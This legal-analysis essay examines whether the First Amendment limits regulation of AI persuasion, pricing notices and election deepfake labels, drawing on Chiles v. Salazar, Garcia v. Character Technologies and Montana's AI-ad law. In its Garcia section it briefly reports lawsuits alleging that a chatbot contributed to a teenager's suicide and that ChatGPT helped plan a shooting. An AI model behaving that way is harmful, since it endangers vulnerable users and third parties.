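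Two lower courts refused to block the law. They saw it as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so it needed just a rational basis. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, replied that the law as applied to Chiles regulated only speech, because speaking was all she did. Calling her words a treatment did not change that, he wrote, because "the First Amendment is no word game." He relied partly on a 1971 case in which California had prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace by wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan against the draft. People usually disturb the peace through conduct such as brawling, but the state had prosecuted this man only for what his jacket said.

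Gorsuch accepted that a law may sometimes restrict speech in the course of regulating conduct without facing strict scrutiny. This can happen when the speech is part of a crime, like an offer to sell contraband, or when the government's reasons are unrelated to any message, as with a ban on outdoor fires that also stops a protester from burning a flag. Colorado could not use either argument. The goals of Chiles's clients were legal, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice.

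Colorado also appealed to the long history of medical regulation. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws have traditionally regulated practitioners' qualifications, not their opinions, and that the first state bill to license counselors dates only from 1976. Informed-consent laws require doctors to disclose certain information, but only in connection with a physical procedure. Patients can sue for malpractice over bad advice, but they must prove that the advice injured them. The malpractice rule suggests that a state would do better to make chatbot companies pay for proven injuries than to punish every attempt to persuade.

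### The one-sided rule and the dissent

The majority also found that Colorado had favored one viewpoint over another. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority and wrote separately, noted that under the law a therapist could tell a gay teenager that changing his orientation was impossible and offer to help him accept it, but could not offer to help him change it. Gorsuch pointed out that many medical experts once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's theory, a state could have barred counselors at that time from affirming gay clients, and courts would probably have upheld the ban.

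The Court sent the case back to the lower courts instead of striking the law down itself. Howe (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that those courts must apply strict scrutiny, and that the Court hinted strongly that the ban would fail.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, agreed that the law restricted what Chiles could say. But she asked whether Colorado was trying to suppress an idea or to stop a harmful treatment that therapists deliver through speech. She cited the broad medical consensus that conversion therapy does not work and harms patients. She also relied on a 1992 decision that let Pennsylvania dictate some of what doctors tell women before an abortion, because the speech was part of practicing medicine. Jackson argued that Chiles remained free to praise conversion therapy and attack the law, but could not object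 to meeting the same standard of care as other therapists.

Jackson's reasoning would help a state regulate a chatbot that offers therapy. It gives much less support to limits on political chatbots, because political argument has no licensed profession, no standard of care, and no treatment apart from the argument itself.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Chiles's sessions resemble machine persuasion in some important ways. She talks with one person in private, tailors what she says to them, and hopes they will change. None of these features turned her speech into conduct. A state that relabels chatbot persuasion as "behavioral manipulation" or "an influence service" should therefore expect a court to reject the label, as happened to Colorado, at least if the court accepts that somebody is speaking.

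That condition matters because Chiles is human. The majority held that her license did not reduce her protection, but it based that protection on the right of "every individual" to decide how to speak. The majority did not address whether speech is protected when no individual chooses the words.

Chiles also says she lets her clients set the goal, whereas a campaign sets its chatbot's goal before the voter types anything. The campaign's speech is probably still protected, since canvassers and preachers also arrive with a purpose, but the difference weakens any claim made on the listener's behalf. Gorsuch stressed that Chiles spoke with "consenting clients", and the targets of covert persuasion have not consented. However, the majority did not relax its test even though Colorado's law covered only minors, so a state can't assume that a chatbot law will survive a First Amendment challenge because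 it is limited to children.

A law that uses the word "change" can repeat the one-sidedness of Colorado's law, though that looks like the easiest feature to avoid. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to try to change a user's political views. A chatbot could then encourage a voter who already supports a new tax, but could not argue with her. For that voter, the state has favored one side. A court might still call the rule neutral across the whole electorate, because it equally shields opponents of the tax from argument. A more careful legislature would also cover encouragement.

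### Whether a neutral limit would face a lower test

A ban on chatbots urging people how to vote would treat every candidate alike, but it would still depend on the subject of the conversation. The majority in Chiles repeated that content-based rules face strict scrutiny "as a general rule". Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would have raised "a different and more difficult question." As she read the precedents, the Court applies strict scrutiny where officials might realistically be suppressing ideas, but has often been more relaxed where that danger is remote. In 2024, for example, it declined to apply strict scrutiny to a viewpoint-neutral limit on trademarks.

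Kagan thought neutral rules about what doctors and counselors say to patients might also qualify for a lower test, because a state can hardly regulate medical care without regulating some speech. She did not decide the point, and only Sotomayor joined her. Jackson would go further for medical treatment, so three of the nine justices are open to a lower test in that field.

Political persuasion fits Kagan's exception poorly because incumbents write election laws and could protect themselves even with a rule that applies equally to everyone. A challenger with little money, for example, may need cheap chatbots more than a governor with a large staff does. A neutral limit on chatbots that give medical or psychological advice fits Kagan's reasoning much better.

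A state might also get intermediate scrutiny by limiting something other than content, such as the number of automated conversations a sender may start in a day, whatever their subject. A limit on "persuasive" conversations would be harder to defend as content-neutral, because an official would have to read the exchange and decide what it was meant to make the user believe.

### Finding a speaker

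A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so anyone arguing that the First Amendment covers its replies has to identify a person or company whose rights are at stake. The company that built the chatbot is the obvious candidate.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), technology trade associations challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined the laws' full range of applications. But a majority also explained that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to show, rank, label or block. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) extends this reasoning to chatbots. AI companies choose the training data, the behavior they reward and the requests their models refuse. When Google's image generator kept producing Black Nazis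 and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed it. Barthold takes this as a sign that everyone recognized the company's editorial control.

Concurring in Moody, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether "a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice" when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. She left the question open. Barthold complains that courts have since treated it as if she had answered it, including a federal appeals court and a North Carolina court in social media cases from 2025.

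Lower courts are also narrowing the editorial argument. In August 2026, a federal district court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a commentary hostile to the ruling, says it protects blocking speech but not recommending it. If other courts applied this distinction to chatbots, a company would have a stronger First Amendment claim for its decision to refuse certain requests than for everything the chatbot writes.

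### The right to receive information

The second candidate is the user. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, observes that limits on AI can raise serious constitutional issues when they affect listeners and readers, even though AI is not human. Barthold considers this the best argument for protection and supports it with Supreme Court decisions. In 1943, the Court reasoned that each householder, not the town, should decide whether to receive leaflets, and ruled for a Jehovah's Witness whom a town had punished for taking them door to door. In 1959, it ruled that Los Angeles could not hold a bookseller responsible for obscene books he did not know about, because he would then stock fewer books, leaving the public less to read.

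*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the closest precedent for a state rule that would let a campaign's chatbot message only voters who had requested it. Federal law let the Postal Service withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Court struck this down as a burden on the addressee's rights. Opponents of the chatbot rule would compare it to the postcard requirement. The state could reply that voters would be telling the campaign, not the government, what they wanted to read, which is much less intimidating.

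Humans wrote the leaflets, books and propaganda in these cases, so the cases don't prove that a right to listen can exist without a human speaker. Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes described the listener's right as following from the speaker's. At other times, the Court has described it as valuable in itself. Distrust of the state is a reason to prefer the second, broader reading, because a government could otherwise dictate what chatbots tell people about its own record.

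### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A court first confronted these questions when the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued Character Technologies. Her son had died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with the company's chatbot, which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of a federal district court in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She objected that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", Courthouse News reports. The company had compared its chatbot to protected media, such as video games, without showing which similarities mattered. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, but she did not rule that it was unprotected.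 She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", so the order supports arguments on both sides.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately. The parties settled without a definitive answer, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). The order therefore binds no other court. The issue has returned in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she argues the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's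 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The case that nobody is speaking

Conway's doubt has academic support. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that speech requires a human being who intends to communicate something. Black cloth is speech when someone wears it as an armband to protest a war, for example, but not when it is a scrap on a factory floor. They find no such intent behind a chatbot's replies. The model has no intentions, and its developers don't know what it will write, can't easily determine its answers in advance, and publicly deny that its output represents their views. Users don't choose the words either. They conclude that nobody can claim a listener's right to the output, because without a speaker there is no speech.

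Others reach similar conclusions for slightly different reasons. Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, would protect only speakers who know what they are saying when they say it. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that when a system like ChatGPT produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating.

Barthold replies that human expression has never depended on such control. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. In a 1995 case, the organizers of a Boston parade kept their protection although they let in nearly every group and gave the parade no single theme. Barthold thinks one human choice anywhere in the process is enough if the product is expressive. This test seems too generous, because even a talking doorbell involves a person's choice to build it. But Atkinson and colleagues ask for more certainty than the law usually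 requires of people. For example, a newspaper owner who lets an editor decide what to print does not know every sentence in tomorrow's edition.

Atkinson and colleagues also make some outdated claims about the limits of AI, including that models cannot make significant innovations. They say a model cannot persuade anyone because it has no beliefs, but models did persuade people in the persuasion experiments. Their legal argument about intent does not depend on these claims, because a very capable machine could still have no message of its own.

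### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

Both papers mostly discuss general-purpose models. Suppose instead that a campaign rents a model and instructs it to ask every voter what worries them, answer from an approved list of facts, and persuade them to support Measure 4. The chatbot holds 200,000 conversations, and nobody at the campaign reads them. The state then bans such chatbots during the month before the vote.

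Barthold's argument works better here than in the cases it mainly addresses. The campaign has written its message down, so there is no need to look for one in a developer's choice of training data. The model's developer is more like the owner of a rented printing press. Voters who choose to reply also have a claim to hear the answer. A court that accepted this argument would probably apply strict scrutiny to the ban and ask why the state had not just required the chatbot to name its sponsor.

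If the campaign claims all 200,000 chatbot conversations as its own speech, it will struggle to disown the ones in which the chatbot invents a fact. That might be a good result, since the campaign could then be liable for defamation or fraud and would have a reason to check what its chatbot says.

Atkinson and colleagues give a less certain answer. They accept that protection becomes more likely the more someone directs a model, and that output may be speech when a developer makes the model produce "a particular or distinct output". The campaign has dictated the conclusion but left the wording to the model. They also call the link between a prompt and the resulting text "tenuous", which counts against the campaign. But they would protect what people do with a model's output. A staff member who generates a letter, reads it and mails it to a voter is clearly speaking, whereas in a live chat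 the machine sends its reply without anyone reviewing it first.

On their theory, a court could therefore protect the letter but not an identical chat message. The two do differ, because someone approved the letter, but that seems a weak reason to let a state ban the chat when people at the campaign chose the side, the facts and the audience for both. The intent theory is more convincing for a general assistant that nobody has told what to say about Measure 4.

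If speech requires an intent to convey a message, a company that secretly instructs its assistant to favor a policy has a better claim to be speaking than a company whose assistant develops a slant by accident. A state that wants to stop the secret instruction would therefore do better to argue that the company is deceiving its users than that nobody is speaking.

The campaign's claim would be weaker if it gave the machine more freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines a state that bans autonomous electioneering and a man who tells an AI system only to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system picks the targets, words, images and outlets. Consultants given the same vague order would have speech rights of their own, but an AI system has none, so a court would have to decide whether the man's choice of goal is enough to support a free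 speech claim. The essay considers whether copyright law, which has dealt with machine authorship for nearly a decade, could offer a model.

Branum (2026) warns in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* that denying protection to AI output could also burden human speech online. If protection depended on human involvement, a volunteer who answers voters' messages with help from a chatbot might have to show which sentences were hers. At a September 2026 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold appeared for NetChoice, one of the trade associations in Moody. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also on the panel, said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that not everything is speech.

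Even if a court adopted the view of Atkinson and colleagues, the state's power to restrict AI output would still be limited. They would apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny to limits on AI output that are likely to affect what people later say themselves. The ban on Measure 4 chatbots might pass that test if it applied to both sides, but a law that banned only the chatbots opposing the measure should not. Kagan noted in Chiles that the Supreme Court does not allow viewpoint discrimination even within unprotected categories such as obscenity and fighting words. A court could likewise give machine output less protection than human speech while still forbidding the government to restrict it by viewpoint.

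## Telling buyers that an offer was personalized: New York's pricing notice

Even if a state cannot restrict a tailored sales pitch, it might be able to make the seller disclose the tailoring. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in May 2025, requires such disclosure for prices. A shop that uses a customer's data to set a price must print this sentence beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." A federal judge upheld the law in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), and his reasoning suggests how an American court would treat a similar notice on sales messages.

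### When the notice applies

The law applies when an algorithm sets a changeable price using personal data and the seller shows that price to a New York consumer. The statute, reprinted in the National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device, including the contents of a shopping cart as well as a medical record. An online shop must therefore post the notice if it automatically takes $10 off a pair of shoes because a customer left them in her cart, but not if it raises umbrella prices for everyone when it rains.

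Insurers and certain financial institutions are exempt. Sellers can also leave out the notice when they offer existing subscribers less than the contract price, and ride-hailing companies can leave it out when they use location data to calculate a fare from distance and time. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and she must first send the seller a letter demanding a correction. A seller that ignores the letter risks a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, even if nobody was harmed.

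### Why the judge chose the lenient test

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on October 8, before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim.

The retailers wanted the court to apply at least the Central Hudson test. They argued that the exemptions singled out some speakers, as Vermont's law had in Sorrell. Rakoff replied that Vermont had restricted what companies could say, while New York only required them to add a fact. Shops could still tell customers that personalized pricing was good for them. In an excerpt published by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he quotes Zauderer's statement that a seller's interest in withholding a fact about its product is "minimal", because courts protect advertising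 for the information it gives buyers.

The retailers also argued that Zauderer covers only notices that correct deceptive advertising. Rakoff disagreed because the Second Circuit, whose precedents bind him, had applied Zauderer to labels telling buyers that products contained mercury. He added that the pricing notice prevents some confusion, since shoppers might otherwise assume that everyone sees the same price.

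### A true sentence that might mislead

Rakoff found the notice factual because the law requires it only when it is true. The retailers objected that a true notice can still mislead, because shoppers might imagine invasive surveillance and higher prices when the shop was only offering a small discount.

The retailers relied on a 2023 decision by another federal appeals court about California's required warning that glyphosate, a weedkiller, was "known" to cause cancer. California law required the warning because one scientific working group had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic, although most of the evidence suggested otherwise. Ordinary readers would have taken "known" to mean that scientists agreed. Rakoff was willing to assume that this reasoning applied in New York, but the retailers had not identified any word in the pricing notice with a similarly misleading technical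 meaning. He called their predictions about shoppers' reactions "entirely speculative".

He also found the notice uncontroversial. A shop that uses personalized pricing can't dispute that it does, even though people disagree about whether the practice is fair. The Second Circuit had already approved a notice telling employees about their rights concerning reproductive health decisions, a much more divisive subject.

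Rakoff's answer on deception is the weakest part of the opinion. Whether a sentence misleads depends on what readers take from it, and he dismissed the case before the retailers could survey anyone. As the retailers point out in their brief, the lawyer's promise of no fees in Zauderer was also literally true, and the Supreme Court thought it self-evident that many readers would not distinguish fees from costs. The Court did not ask Ohio for a survey. The retailers could fairly ask why courts should give a state's guess about readers so much more weight than theirs.

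### Where Zauderer stops

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called NIFLA, shows which notices fall outside the lenient Zauderer test. California had imposed two notices on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. One required licensed centers to tell women that the state sponsored services including abortion, and whom to contact. The Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to this notice because it concerned services that the centers did not provide and a subject that was controversial.

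Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court did not decide whether Zauderer applied to this notice, because the notice failed even under that test. California had no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics, and its lawyer denied at oral argument that such confusion was the reason for the law. The Court therefore considered the harm "purely hypothetical". It also objected that the law covered a "curiously narrow subset of speakers" and that the required detail could drown out the centers' own message.

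New York's notice is less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it describes the shop's own price, is eleven words long, and gives shoppers information they usually have no way of getting themselves.

### The appeal

The retailers have appealed to the Second Circuit. They argue that the notice will make shoppers think the algorithm found the highest price they would pay, or used their medical records. Several small retailers swore that they had never used customer data to raise prices. The retailers compare the notice to a label saying that fruit was "not harvested by American labor", which could be true and still make buyers suspicious. They also object that legislators held no substantive hearings and identified no actual injury to consumers. They say New York could instead have required the notice only when certain kinds of data are used to raise a price. At a minimum, they want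 to amend their complaint and introduce consumer surveys.

The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) replies that shops can explain beside the notice which data they use. The Attorney General doubts that anyone would think the price of grilling tools depended on a Social Security number. On discounts, the brief cites a study in which Instacart, a grocery delivery service, charged five prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Nobody could easily say which of those prices were discounts. This is a good answer to the retailers' narrower proposal, because a shop could set a high list price and call everything below it a discount. The study is weaker evidence of personalized pricing, since a shop might also assign prices at random to test demand.

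New York probably has the better argument on which test applies. The price of a pair of shoes is plainly a fact about the seller's own offer, unlike the customer details in the DoorDash case. If the Second Circuit applied Central Hudson instead, the lack of hearings could hurt the state, as the lack of evidence hurt New York City in the DoorDash case. The retailers' best chance may be a ruling that Rakoff dismissed the case too soon.

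The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief supporting the retailers, lists the appeal as pending.

### From notices to bans

A second New York pricing law has been less successful in the same federal district. On September 29, 2026, in a suit brought by RealPage, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked a provision that barred landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage sells such software. As Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, Caproni held that the recommendations were commercial speech even though software generated them, and that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. She called the decision a "close call".

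Her ruling is compatible with Rakoff's because the rent law restricted recommendations, while the pricing notice law only requires a disclosure. Devlin thinks Rakoff's ruling mainly threatens laws that restrict pricing recommendations, whether they regulate the software vendors or the businesses that follow the advice.

Legislators are now passing such restrictions. On November 12, 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Seattle had enacted a similar ban the month before, and that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already had theirs. The New York state legislature passed one in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. The city's bill allows fines of up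 to $1,000 per violation and exempts genuine discounts and loyalty programs. In *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026), an Uber spokesperson objects that the ban would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, replies that it would not affect discounts.

The exemption for discounts will be hard to apply because city officials would have to decide which of the five egg prices was a discount. The state's lawyers used the same question to show that the retailers' proposal was unworkable.

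A ban on personalized prices could face a more lenient test than the notice does. The city can argue that it regulates how much money a shop collects, which is conduct, and that any effect on speech is incidental. A software vendor would cite the RealPage decision and reply that the city is suppressing its advice. The city's argument is stronger when a shop sets prices with its own software, because no vendor is advising the shop.

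A state could not defend a ban on tailored sales messages in this way, because a sales message is only speech. The ban would have to survive scrutiny under Sorrell, so the notice is the more realistic option for sales messages.

### A notice for tailored sales messages

Suppose New York required sellers to add "This message was written for you using your personal data." Rakoff's reasoning would support this notice only if the law required it exactly when every word was true. If a system chose one of ten prewritten advertisements for a customer, the notice would be false because nobody wrote that advertisement for her. The law would have to cover only messages that a system composed or reworded using the customer's data, or require a different sentence for the others.

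A tailored advertisement also differs from a personalized price because it need not change the terms of sale. Rakoff stressed that the price is one of those terms. He distinguished a 1996 decision in which the Second Circuit rejected a required label on dairy products because it served only "consumer curiosity" about a production method that had no discernible effect on the product. A shoe seller could argue that a notice about tailored advertising also serves only curiosity, since the shoes and their price are the same for everyone.

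The state could respond by citing the Second Circuit's 2025 decision about a law requiring social media companies to publish their moderation policies. Rakoff read that decision to mean that helping users make informed choices about where to spend their time is a good enough reason to require a disclosure. A buyer who knows that a system picked the selling points for her might similarly look for an independent review. The state's argument is reasonable, but less certain than its argument about prices.

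A state would have a stronger case for requiring a notice from a shopping assistant. Someone who asks an assistant to find running shoes is using its advice as a service, so a notice about how it produced the advice describes the company's own service. But many users already expect the advice to be personal. In NIFLA, California lost partly because it could not show that women were unaware of what the notice would tell them. A state would need evidence that users did not realize, for instance, that the assistant was drawing on their past purchases.

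Copying the pricing law's definition of personal data would cause another problem. A customer who mentioned her flat feet would see the notice on every reply that took them into account, and she would soon stop reading it. The law could instead cover only information from outside the current conversation, such as purchase records or earlier chats. The notice would then be more informative, but it would not appear on replies tailored only to what the customer had just typed, which may persuade her more than replies based on stored data.

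Many shoppers would find it more useful to know who is paying for the recommendation. A notice that a shoe manufacturer paid the assistant's owner would correct the false impression that the advice is impartial, so it would fit even the retailers' narrow reading of Zauderer.

### Why the reasoning stops at politics

Rakoff's main premise does not hold for a campaign, because courts protect political speech for the speaker's sake as well as the listener's, and choosing what to leave out is part of making an argument. A campaign could also compare itself to the licensed centers in NIFLA, which had to deliver the state's message while trying to persuade women of the opposite. The comparison is imperfect, because the tailoring notice would describe the campaign's own message. But the notice may make a voter trust the argument less, and the state would have caused that in the middle of a political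 conversation. The state would have to defend the notice under the separate legal test for election disclosure.

Exemptions would also pose a greater legal risk in a law requiring notice on tailored political messages. Rakoff could treat the exemptions for banks and insurers as harmless because other laws already regulate those companies. If a state exempted officeholders' newsletters, challengers would have good reason to suspect that incumbents were protecting themselves.

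The law should attach the notice to offers to sell something, not to the assistant as a whole, because an assistant can move from shoes to elections within one conversation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, recently vetoed a bill of the broader kind, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. She objected that it applied "regardless of context", even to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and might therefore violate the First Amendment (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

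## Disclosure in election advertising: Montana's AI label and Washington's ad records

New York's pricing notice would be harder to defend on a campaign message, but election law has long required political advertisers to make disclosures. Some laws require a label that voters see on the message itself. Others require someone to keep a record of who paid for the message and whom it reached, which journalists and rivals can look up. In September 2026, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing an AI labeling law against one political committee. Three months earlier, Washington State's highest court had left in place a $35 million judgment against Meta, the owner of Facebook, for withholding advertising records.

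### Montana's label for hostile images

According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), Montana's 2025 law covers AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. In the 60 days before an election, campaigns may run such ads only with a disclaimer that the legislature drafted. Violators risk civil penalties and criminal prosecution.

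Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government, mailed voters AI-altered pictures of legislators whose records they disliked. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the challengers' lawyers, describes pictures of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, and of another pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Candidates and their allies filed complaints, and in May 2026 Bartel and the committee sued. At an August hearing, the state's side argued that the law only requires disclosure, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026).

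Judge Susan Watters ruled on September 16 that the law probably violates the First Amendment. *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), an opinion column critical of the law, attributes the injunction to concerns about viewpoint discrimination. Those concerns are understandable because, under the law's wording, someone who uses AI to flatter a candidate has to worry only about deceiving voters, while a critic also has to worry about damaging a reputation, which is often the purpose of criticism.

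By then, the state's election regulator, Commissioner Christopher Gallus, had called Bartel's mailers satire, which the law exempts, and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. But Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that Watters still considered the fear of enforcement legitimate because of the earlier complaints and the commissioner's actions. The exemption is of little use in a campaign if a speaker can rely on it only after months of investigation.

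The order protects only Bartel and his committee, and only while the case continues. Another Montana campaign that sends out similar pictures could still face a complaint.

### California's labels and Mrs. McIntyre's leaflets

California had already lost a similar case. Christopher Kohls made a parody video that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and challenged two state laws in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). One law, AB 2839, let people sue over deceptive AI-generated election content. It exempted satire only if the satirist labeled it as digitally manipulated. The label had to be at least as large as any other text in the video, which would have made it fill Kohls's screen.

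Judge John Mendez struck the law down in August 2025, finding that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. As Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) explains, he accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but held that the state had not chosen the least restrictive means. The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove reported election deepfakes within 72 hours. He blocked it because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what users post. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*, he gave no opinion on whether AB 2655 also violated free speech.

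A federal judge held Hawaii's disclaimer requirement unconstitutional in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports, but Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes remains in force while a challenge proceeds. This is weak support for Minnesota's law, because Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to block the ban for one challenger, a state legislator, on the ground that she had waited 16 months to ask.

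These laws target fabricated pictures and recordings, so most would not cover a chatbot that makes true arguments. *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is closer to machine persuasion because it concerned ordinary political argument. Margaret McIntyre wrote leaflets against a school tax and handed them out at public meetings, signing some only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for her, reasoning that an author may include or omit a name like any other part of a document's content, and that anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation.

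The Court distinguished her leaflets from campaign spending reports, which reveal less about a person's beliefs than a signed pamphlet does. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight justices upheld a rule that certain televised political ads must name their sponsor. A state can therefore probably require a well-funded campaign to put its name on a chatbot, but it has a much weaker case for requiring this of a parent who acts alone.

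That distinction used to be easy to draw because a person with little money could not reach many people. McIntyre relied on her son and a friend to help distribute her leaflets. With a chatbot, someone like her could argue with thousands of voters for a modest sum. An exemption for anyone who spends less than a fixed amount will therefore cover some campaigns that reach a very large number of voters. An exemption based on the number of voters contacted would work better, though no court has decided whether a wide reach weakens McIntyre's right to anonymity.

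### Which labels change anything

Courts ask whether a label helps voters, and experiments on the most obvious label, one saying that AI wrote the message, have been discouraging. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95 percent of those shown a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much readers' opinions changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

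In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether they were true or false, but the effect was a third as large as that of labeling them false. AI labels probably matter more for news because a reader has to trust whoever reports an event, but can judge an argument about college athletes on its merits. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is therefore a better guide to how labels would affect a chatbot that argues.

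Telling people that the speaker is biased against their side has a larger effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning made people argue back more and reduced persuasion by 28 percent, which left most of the effect intact. Because ChatGPT was correcting errors, the warning also left people more misinformed than they would have been without it.

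The short literacy lesson in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* also offered some protection, and it has a legal advantage over any label. A state can teach it in schools or print it in the voter guide without making a campaign say anything, so nobody could challenge it as compelled speech. However, the lesson is likely to work better if people read it just before a conversation than if they heard it months earlier.

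The evidence therefore favors telling voters whose side a chatbot is on over telling them that it is a machine. The comparison is rough, because Gallegos and colleagues tested single messages, while the bias warning came before a conversation. A sponsor's name is also milder than an accusation of bias and may have a smaller effect.

A state should also defend a label in court as a way to inform voters. That defense can succeed even if informed voters go on to agree with the chatbot. If the state instead argues that the label makes campaign speech less persuasive, it concedes that it wants to weaken the speech.

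### Washington's record of who paid and who was reached

Washington State has required companies that sell political advertising to keep records since the 1970s. In 2018, its election regulator specified what digital platforms must keep: a copy of each ad, the candidate or measure it concerns, who paid, how much and by what method, which kinds of people the ad targeted and reached, and how many times it appeared. Anyone may ask to see the records. Under the current rule, a platform that answers by email has two business days to respond.

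Meta announced that it would stop accepting ads about Washington elections in December 2018, but some still got through. Between 2019 and 2021, three people made 12 requests for records of such ads. Meta's public Ad Library already contained much of the information, but it left out sponsors' street addresses, exact costs, payment details, the targeted audience and exact viewing figures. Meta admitted that its responses to the requests broke the state's disclosure law. In *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the nine justices of the Washington Supreme Court had to decide whether that law violated Meta's freedom of speech and whether the penalty could stand.

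The trial court had found 411 ads with missing information. It counted them twice, for 822 violations, because separate requests covered the same ads. At the maximum of $10,000 each, the penalty came to $8.22 million, and the judge tripled it to $24.66 million because the violations were intentional. Legal costs, also tripled, added $10.52 million.

The justices split into three groups of three.

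| | Whitener's group | Mungia's group | Gordon McCloud's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the disclosure law | Exacting scrutiny | Lenient Zauderer test | Probably strict scrutiny |
| Meta's free speech claim | Rejected | Rejected | Return to trial court for fact-finding |
| How to count violations | Each ad, for each request | Each ad once | Each ad, for each request |
| Is the fine excessive? | No | No | Yes |

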